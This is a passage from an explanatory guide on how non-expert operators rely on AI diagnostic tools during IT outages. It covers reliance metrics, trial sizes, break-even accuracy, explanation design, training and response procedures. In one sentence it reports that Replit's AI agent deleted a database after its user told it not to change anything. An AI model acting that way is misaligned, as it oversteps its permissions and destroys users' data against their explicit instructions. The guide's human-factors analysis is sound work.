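Suppose 100 operators each name a cause for the checkout failure, and 40 are right. The tool then shows half the operators the correct diagnosis and the other half a wrong one. Each half has 20 operators who were right at first and 30 who were wrong. If 24 of the 30 who were wrong accept the correct diagnosis, relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 80%. If 12 of the 20 who were right keep their answer after seeing the wrong diagnosis, relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 60%.

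These rates leave out the 30 operators who were wrong at first and then saw a wrong diagnosis. This may be the largest group among non-experts, and it includes people who didn't know what was wrong and followed the tool's instruction to restart the database. Asking for a first answer also makes operators think about the fault before they see the tool's diagnosis, which they won't do if the diagnosis arrives with the alert.

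Two simpler rates are better for the main trial: the share of operators who take the right action after the aid gives a correct diagnosis, and the share who follow a wrong diagnosis. Operators don't have to give an answer before seeing the diagnosis for either rate to be measured, and the group without an aid shows how many would have succeeded anyway.

A team should report both rates in whichever pair it uses, because one can rise while the other falls. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were more likely to switch to correct advice when the explanation included examples than when it only pointed out important features. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. Both effects were statistically significant, though their sizes were very uncertain.

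A combined reliance score can also rise when people get no better at catching the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the AI was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, but the difference was not significant. For an operator who might restart a healthy database on the AI's wrong advice, the override rate matters more than the overall gain.

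### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether training reduces commission errors from 20.5% to 4.5%, the rates in the second life-support experiment among students who had never seen the aid fail and those who had. A common approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. The result is 7.84 × 0.206 / 0.0256, or about 64 people per group and 128 in all. The original experiment's 44 people per group would have given a power of only about 65%.

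A study needs fewer people to detect a larger effect. About 20 people per group would be enough to detect the difference in the first life-support experiment, where 7% of students went wrong without an aid and 43% went wrong when given a wrong diagnosis. Some participants will drop out or fail to follow instructions, so it is wise to recruit extra people. The study by He and colleagues needed 230 people, recruited 324 and kept 234.

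Few organizations have 128 operators, but a small trial can still expose a serious problem. If four out of ten operators restart the healthy database, the true rate is very unlikely to be below 10%, and the team has good reason to change the explanation. A reassuring result is much weaker evidence, because even if none of the ten restarts it, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

### The accuracy at which a tool breaks even

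The trial's three groups provide what a team needs to work out how accurate the tool must be to help on average. Let u be the share of operators who succeed unaided, c the share who succeed with a correct diagnosis, and w the share who succeed with a wrong one. If the tool is right in a share A of incidents, the average success rate with the tool is:

A × c + (1 − A) × w

The tool helps when this is greater than u. Provided that correct diagnoses help more than wrong ones, that means:

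A > (u − w) / (c − w)

For that experiment, u is 0.93 (13 of 14 students), c is about 1, and w is 0.57 (the 24 of 42 students who did not follow the wrong diagnosis). The break-even accuracy is 0.36 / 0.43, or about 83%.

This simplified calculation counts everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis as having found the right one. If some of them did not, w is lower and the break-even accuracy is higher. The figure also depends heavily on the 14 unaided students. If one more of them had failed, the break-even accuracy would have been 67%, and if all 14 had succeeded, it would have been 100%. A team basing a purchase on this calculation needs to test a much larger unaided group.

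In an invented group of novices, 30% succeed unaided, 80% succeed with a correct diagnosis and 10% succeed with a wrong one. Their break-even accuracy is 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29%. The table shows each group's average success rate with tools of different accuracy.

| Operators | No tool | Tool right 30% of the time | Tool right 70% of the time | Tool right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-support students | 93% | 70% | 87% | 96% |
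| Invented novices | 30% | 31% | 59% | 73% |

A tool that is right 70% of the time nearly doubles the novices' success rate but lowers the trained students'. The novices benefit because they had little chance of succeeding alone. But only 10% of them succeed after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 57% of the students. An organization could see a large average improvement among its weakest operators and wrongly conclude that they can be left to supervise the tool.

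The formula assumes that the faults the tool gets wrong are no harder for people to fix than the rest. If the tool mostly fails on faults that operators couldn't have fixed on their own, its mistakes do less harm, and lower accuracy may be enough.

Researchers have also estimated a break-even point directly from experiments. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies and found that aids began to help at about 65% accuracy (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%). An earlier review by Wickens and Dixon had put the figure at 70%. Most of these aids warned of events such as aircraft conflicts and did not diagnose faults. Only two of the 12 studies, both by the same research group, found that an aid made people perform worse, and the break-even point could not be estimated without them.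 *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, by Bartlett and McCarley, found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved people's performance, but one with 60% reliability did not. These results are roughly consistent with each other, but the formula shows why no single figure can apply to every operator.

### When a wrong action is worse than none

So far, the calculation treats every failure alike, but an operator who waits for help does less damage than one who restarts a healthy database. The team can account for this difference by subtracting the harm from each group's success rate before using the formula.

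Suppose the novices do nothing harmful when left alone or given a correct diagnosis, but 70% of them restart the database when the tool wrongly identifies it as the cause. If a needless restart is as bad as a recovery is good, w falls from 0.10 to 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60, and the break-even accuracy rises from 29% to 0.90 / 1.40, or 64%. If a restart is three times as bad, w becomes −2.0 and the break-even accuracy is 82%. Unless the organization can prevent the restart, the tool must therefore be much more accurate to help novices than the original 29% suggested.

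Bansal and colleagues add the cost of checking. In their model, a right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and a person who solves the problem instead of accepting the AI's answer pays λ points for the effort. If that person is right with probability a, accepting the AI's answer is worthwhile when its chance of being right is at least:

a − λ / (1 + β)

If a specialist is right 95% of the time and loses half a point for investigating, the threshold is 70% when a mistake loses one point and 90% when it loses nine. The more harmful the mistake, the closer the tool must come to the specialist's accuracy.

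For a novice who is right only 30% of the time, the same formula gives thresholds of 5% and 25%. Taken literally, these thresholds mean the novice should act on a diagnosis that is probably wrong, even when a mistake would be very serious. This is absurd, and it happens because the model only lets the operator accept the answer or solve the problem alone. A real operator can also wait or call someone. If calling the specialist loses the same half a point, the novice should use the specialist's threshold.

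### Feedback after launch

A trial covers only a few faults and one version of the tool, so the organization has to keep measuring how well the explanations work once operators use the tool at work. Feedback buttons and ticket records are harder to interpret than they seem, because the organization can easily mistake missing feedback for approval.

*LLMs in Network Operations* (Vieyra) describes a diagnostic tool used at a telecommunications network's control center. The tool combined fixed rules with a language model and had processed 132,096 faults by May 2026. Of its 4,485 feedback records, only 65 (1.4%) were corrections made by people, and the rest were automatic closures. Counting those closures as agreement would give the false impression that operators had accepted 98.6% of the diagnoses.

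This is one author's report about one control center, posted on the forum LessWrong, which automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with the help of a language model. Its formula for spotting badly calibrated confidence is also wrong, because it would flag a tool whose confident diagnoses needed fewer corrections, as a good tool's should. The figures are best taken as an example of what can go wrong with feedback data.

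Vieyra suspects that operators rarely corrected the tool because they trusted it too much. They may equally have ignored it, fixed the fault without filling in a form, or found that it was usually right. The records don't show which of these happened.

Repair time is not a reliable substitute for operators' corrections. The system counted a diagnosis as useful if the repair took less than 150 hours, but Vieyra reports that this measure conflicted with operators' corrections in about 23% of power faults. This is probably because an operator who corrects a wrong diagnosis may then repair the fault quickly, so the system counts the wrong diagnosis as useful. A company that trained its tool on such data would reward some of the tool's mistakes.

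A better method is for a specialist to review a random sample of incidents, including those that closed automatically. For each, the specialist records the confirmed cause, the tool's diagnosis and the operator's first action. Reviewing 100 of the 4,420 automatic closures would give the tool's accuracy on them to within about ten percentage points. Unreviewed incidents should stay in a separate category and not count as correct.

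A trial needs a separate sample of rare faults, because an average over all incidents would hardly change if the tool failed on every rare fault. In Vieyra's network, 89% of the 174 additions to the tool's reference guides concerned the two most common classes of fault. For two rarer classes, the tool relied on generic guides for weeks, and nobody received an alert. The trial also goes out of date when the vendor changes the model or the wording of its explanations. New staff are the best people to repeat it with, because they have not yet seen the tool fail.

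## Writing the explanation and the response procedure so that errors are caught

An organization cannot ensure that its AI tool is always right, but it can decide what the tool's message contains and what an operator may do after reading it. In the invented checkout outage, the tool attributes the outage to an overloaded database and recommends a restart, but the real cause is a lowered connection limit. The message and the procedure should let the operator discover the mistake before restarting anything.

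### Keeping observation and inference apart

The tool's message might read: "The database is overloaded. Calls to it have slowed from 0.1 seconds to five seconds, so checkout requests are timing out. Restart the database." The slow calls are a measurement and the overload is a guess about their cause, but the message presents both as facts.

The version below uses the same data and still suggests the wrong cause, because the tool cannot see the record of settings changes.

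| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Observed | Checkout requests have been timing out since 14:05. The checkout service waits about five seconds for each database call, up from 0.1 seconds. |
| Sources | The checkout service's request records, 14:05 to 14:06 today. The guide "Slow checkout", last edited two years ago. |
| Inferred | The database may be overloaded. |
| Not examined | The database's own measurements. Recent changes to settings. |
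| Check | Open the database's own response-time graph. An overload would show as a rise at about 14:05. |
| If the graph is flat | Do not restart the database. The outage is real, but its cause is elsewhere. Look for anything that changed shortly before 14:05, starting with the checkout service. |
| Risk | A restart would disconnect every other service that uses the database. |
| Call | The engineer on call for the checkout service, with a phone number. |

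The check is the most important line. Its result has to be different if the diagnosis is wrong. Looking for more slow calls fails this test, because a shortage of connections causes them too. The same model writes the diagnosis and the check, so it may choose a bad check. A team can reduce this risk by writing checks in advance for the most common diagnoses and having the software attach the right one. An unfamiliar fault won't have a prewritten check, so the operator needs a specialist.

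Dates matter because old documents can mislead, as Amazon's outdated wiki did. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts judged an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could inspect the underlying evidence. They tried to work out how reliable the sources were even though the study had hidden the sources' identities. People therefore seem to want information about sources, though the finding doesn't show that they would judge it well.

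Some evidence also supports putting the observations before the suggested cause. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers most when shown first, and much less after shoppers had read the reviews themselves. Shopping is very different from incident response, but the change adds only a few seconds of reading for the operator.

The message should probably not promise a result, such as "a restart will restore the checkout in two minutes". *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports preliminary results in which people seemed to override fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations when it also predicted an outcome. With a predicted outcome, they overrode 29.1% of the wrong recommendations. The message can still warn about the damage a restart would do, because that gives the operator a reason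 to check first.

### One cause or several

Some tools list several possible causes. InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026) describes a system that ranks hypotheses about where a failure began and how it spread. Such a list suits specialists better than non-expert operators, who may be unable to choose between the causes.

An alternative is to set out the evidence for each possible cause without recommending one. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared this design with a single recommendation and with an explanation that made no recommendation. The explanation alone led to less over-reliance than the recommendation, but with it people failed to rely on the AI in 41% of the cases where it was right. Showing evidence for each hypothesis reduced this figure to 24%, and people took no longer to decide than with a recommendation.

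Those participants could weigh the evidence. Designs that help specialists may do less for non-specialists. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians were right 70% of the time with a new way of presenting AI diagnoses and 45% of the time without AI. Non-radiologists did only marginally better with the new design than with highlights on the image. They also depended more on the AI and were more vulnerable to its errors.

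A non-expert operator can probably use a short list of possible causes if it comes with a check that distinguishes them. In the checkout example, the message could list an overloaded database and a checkout service that has run out of connections. The operator can tell which it is from the database's response-time graph. A list of five causes without checks mostly gives the operator five things to try. If the list has to be longer, ordering it by how quick and harmless each check is would be safer than using the model's own ranking.

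### Making an error easy to see

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that explanations fail to reduce over-reliance when checking them takes as much work as solving the problem. The paper tests this in five online experiments with 731 people.

Each person saw a maze with four exits and had to choose the exit that the path from the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Some people saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw an explanation of how to reach it. When the AI was wrong, the route in the explanation went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could catch the mistake. The table shows how often people accepted wrong suggestions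 in the hard mazes.

| Explanation | What it showed when the AI was wrong | Over-reliance in hard mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the suggested exit | High |
| Written route ("left, up, right") | A list of moves, one of them through a wall | About the same as with no explanation |
| Highlighted route | A line that crossed a wall | Lower |
| Highlight that stopped at the wall | A line that never reached the exit | Lower than with no explanation, but not clearly lower than with the full highlight |
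| Highlight that changed colour at the wall | A line that turned blue where it broke the rules | 0% |

The highlighted route made no clear difference in the easy and medium mazes. In the easy ones, people could find the exit almost as quickly as they could check the route. The last two rows come from an exploratory experiment with only 16 and 15 people, so the 0% is encouraging but imprecise. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent, so over-reliance is at least partly a choice about effort.

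A typical AI diagnosis resembles the written route, which was hard to check and didn't help. Its errors are also harder to see than those in the maze, where the wall was on the screen and anyone could recognize it. The paragraph about the overloaded database contains no visible contradiction, and the evidence against it is in a graph that the operator has to open and know how to read.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) propose "defeaters", signals that automatically show a reason to doubt the system's advice. One kind shows a possible problem with the data, such as a note that the call times include any wait for a connection. The other presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as the database's normal response times. The researchers acknowledge that too many signals could overload people or become a routine that they ignore. It is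 therefore better to show one strong contradiction than a dozen weak ones. If software can tell that the contradiction is decisive, the tool should withhold the diagnosis.

Pointing to a location can also do harm. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants had up to five seconds to decide whether any of the 81 bars in a picture of a chocolate mould was faulty. A simulated AI first told them whether it had found a fault, and in half of the experiment a red box also marked where the fault was supposed to be.

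The study consisted of two experiments with 30 people each. The table shows the share of wrong decisions in the second, which used only faults that were hard to see.

| AI's verdict and box | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Right verdict, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a real fault, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% (not significant) |
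| Reported a fault that was not there | 9.5% | 6.7% (not significant) |

The boxes nearly eliminated errors when they were correct. They were most harmful when the AI correctly detected a fault but marked the wrong place. Eye tracking showed that with a misplaced box, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds with no box, and looked at the real fault less often. Many apparently missed the fault because they saw that the marked bar was fine and concluded that the whole mould was fine. The boxes still halved errors overall, from 24.3% to 12.5%, because correct boxes were much more common than misplaced ones.

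The wrong checkout diagnosis is the same kind of mistake, because the outage is real but the tool names the wrong component. An operator could open the database graph, see nothing unusual and dismiss the alert as false. So the rewritten message covers the case where the graph is flat, telling the operator that the outage is still real and where to look next.

### Showing sources beside the answer

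Experiments with language models have found that sources help, though less than one might hope. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults answered eight yes-or-no factual questions that most people get wrong on their own. Each question came with a language model's response, and half of the responses were wrong. The responses included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

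| Response included | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow the model more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. When the model was wrong, adding an explanation removed most of the benefit of the sources. Warren similarly found that people used the evidence less often when they also had a written explanation, though they returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed.

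The best format depends on how accurate the model is. If the model is right in a share A of cases, sources alone give an average success rate of 73.4A + 31.8(1 − A) percent, and sources with an explanation give 79.9A + 23.1(1 − A) percent. Adding the explanation therefore improves the average when A is above about 57%. If following a wrong answer does three times as much harm as missing a right one, that threshold rises to about 80%. These percentages come from trivia questions, but the same reasoning applies to incidents. A full explanation is more suitable for a reversible fix than for a restart that could do damage.

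Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When the model was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The message should show the relevant reading itself, such as a small graph of the database's response times, because many operators won't follow a link to it. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, so a link to an outdated guide may not help in the same way.

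People were also right more often when a wrong explanation contradicted itself (30.3%) than when it was consistent (16.7%). One such explanation said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. This is another reason to include the raw numbers. A tool that smooths every discrepancy out of its text could remove one of the few clues that a non-expert can use.

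### Asking for the operator's view first

Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested designs that do this, called cognitive forcing functions, including one that made people wait before the AI's explanation appeared. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs made people rely less on the AI's advice when it was wrong, but also when it was right.

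Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarizing other research, reports that forcing functions reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. It also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested 214 people on writing tasks in which an AI showed its plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about changing a step, some did both and some did neither. People missed fewer planted errors with the assumption questions than with the "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from the people who had no questions. In the paper's adjusted analysis,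 the result for accuracy is in the opposite direction. The abstract recommends the assumption questions, but the study is weak support for adding either kind.

Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved problems before seeing an AI's answer. When the answers differed, the odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42% for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after controlling for who was right. An operator who is confident in a wrong theory could therefore reject a correct diagnosis.

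Asking a non-expert operator to guess the cause of an outage is therefore unlikely to help much. The procedure could instead ask the operator to write down, before opening the database graph, what it should show if the tool is right, such as "response time rises at 14:05". A flat line would then be harder to overlook or misremember, mistakes that some of the life-support students seem to have made. Researchers would need to test this step, but it takes only a few seconds and doesn't require a theory about the fault.

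### Practising with wrong diagnoses

A warning that the tool can be wrong is easy to give but weak. In the life-support experiments, every student heard such a warning, but those who had also encountered a wrong diagnosis were much less likely to follow the next one.

However, showing people the AI's mistakes does not always help them judge when to rely on it. In the hotel-review exercise that He and colleagues designed, people corrected the words the AI had highlighted as reasons, judged each verdict and then saw the correct answer. Among people who were wrong at first and saw correct advice, the share who switched to it fell from 38% to 30%. The share who kept a correct answer after seeing wrong advice did not improve either, going from 64% to 61%.

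People already trusted the AI too little, which was part of the problem. They thought it was right on about six reviews in ten, when it was right on eight, and the exercise then showed them an even higher share of errors. People who saw the AI's errors first had the largest drop in how often they followed correct advice, from 43% to 29%, though the order had no clear statistical effect.

The two kinds of training also taught different things. The life-support students learned that checking works, because they could compare the aid's diagnosis with readings that proved it wrong. People working with hotel reviews could learn that the AI was fallible, but they had no such readings and no other reliable way to tell which verdicts were wrong. This is only a plausible explanation, because the tasks and participants also differed.

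Training for operators should therefore use faults where a check can show whether the diagnosis is right. A session might include six saved diagnoses from the organization's own tool, with one or two of them wrong, depending on how often the tool is wrong in practice. The operator responds to each diagnosis in a copy of the system, and a colleague then shows which reading would have exposed the error. An organization that also plans a trial of the tool should run it before the training, because trained operators will already expect some diagnoses to be wrong. A separate session should cover outages that the tool fails to report.

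### A procedure for the first 15 minutes

Even a well-trained operator will sometimes believe a wrong diagnosis, so the response procedure should limit the resulting damage. Five rules cover most of what this requires.

Operators should first take reversible actions, meaning those they can undo within minutes without losing data. Restoring the old connection limit is reversible because the operator can set it back to ten. Restarting the database is not, because it interrupts work that no one can resume. During an outage, a non-expert cannot tell which actions are reversible, so someone who knows the system should list them in advance.

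The procedure should have the operator save evidence before restarting anything, because a restart can erase information that would identify the cause, such as the list of requests waiting for a connection. A prepared script can copy the logs, current settings and open connections in under a minute. If the script fails, the operator takes screenshots and continues with the procedure. The team can later use the saved evidence to confirm the cause, which it needs to do to judge the tool's accuracy.

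**Destructive steps should require a second person's approval.** *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that second opinions on an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether they came from a person or from another AI. This is usually worthwhile for a destructive step, because wrongly refusing a restart wastes some time, while wrongly approving one can destroy data. The second person should look at the readings before hearing the AI's diagnosis, or both people may make the same mistake. An operator who works alone can use the hosting company's support line. Where possible, the system's permissions should enforce the rule, because an AI agent may not follow instructions. Replit's agent deleted a database after its user had told it not to change anything.

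The procedure should also require less paperwork for the cautious choice. An operator should have to give a reason for restarting the database, but not for declining to. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that people stop challenging a system if they have to write a long justification each time they disagree with it. They also cite research by Skitka and others in which people made fewer commission and omission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Other researchers doubt that accountability helps.

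**The operator should call a specialist after a fixed time, even if a theory looks promising.** Without a fixed limit, an operator can easily spend an hour following one AI suggestion after another. The limit should be counted from the alert and depend on how long the specialist needs to start work. If the organization wants to end outages within 30 minutes and the specialist takes 15 to get online, calling at ten minutes leaves five for the repair.

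**Operators should have a written procedure that works without the AI.** The tool may fail in the same outage as the system it monitors. A one-page guide stored elsewhere should explain how to confirm the problem, find recent changes, undo the latest one and reach a specialist. It may also reduce mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% made that error, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

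In the checkout outage, the procedure could go like this:

| Time | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| 14:05 | Receives the alert, tries to buy something and sees the payment page time out. Sets a ten-minute timer. |
| 14:06 | Reads the AI's message. Writes down that the database's response time should have risen at 14:05 if the message is right. |
| 14:07 | Opens the graph and finds a flat line. Rejects the diagnosis and leaves the database running. |
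| 14:08 | Opens the record of changes and finds the new connection limit from 14:02. Runs the script that saves the evidence. |
| 14:09 | Restores the limit to 100 and tells the person who changed it. |
| 14:11 | Buys something successfully. Keeps watching the error rate. |
| 14:15 | Calls the specialist if customers still cannot pay, whatever the AI now suggests. |

The new limit may take effect only after the checkout service restarts, as in Lightrun's example. Restarting the service is much safer than restarting the database, but it still belongs on the list of actions that require saving evidence first. If the operator finds no recent change or cannot understand the graph, they should leave the database alone and call the specialist early, since the procedure doesn't require them to find the cause.

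### The cost of checking during an outage

If the diagnosis is right, every check prolongs the outage, and customers cannot pay while the operator reads graphs and looks for a second person. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that prompts for reflection are unsuitable when people have only seconds to decide.

For most incidents, a simple calculation answers the objection. Suppose a check takes c minutes, the tool is wrong with probability q, the check catches a share s of its errors, and acting on a wrong diagnosis adds W minutes to the outage. The check saves time on average if:

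q × s × W > c

If the tool is wrong 30% of the time, the check catches 80% of the errors, and a needless restart adds ten minutes, the check saves 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes one minute but not if it takes five. If the tool were wrong only 5% of the time, even a one-minute check would take more time than it saved. This calculation includes only time, however. If the wrong action could destroy data, the check may be worthwhile even with a very accurate tool.

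The formula also shows when to skip a check. Undoing a recent change may take a minute and do little harm if it was unnecessary, so W is small and the operator should usually just try it and treat the result as the check. Where seconds matter, as in some industrial plants, the organization has to choose the safe action in advance, and the operator should take it before reading any diagnosis.

### What EU law requires

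Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply them in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output and stop the system.

The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A diagnostic tool in a power company's control room could fall under it, while one that explains an online shop's outages probably would not. According to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

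The article requires awareness of automation bias but doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider might try to meet this requirement with a written warning alone.
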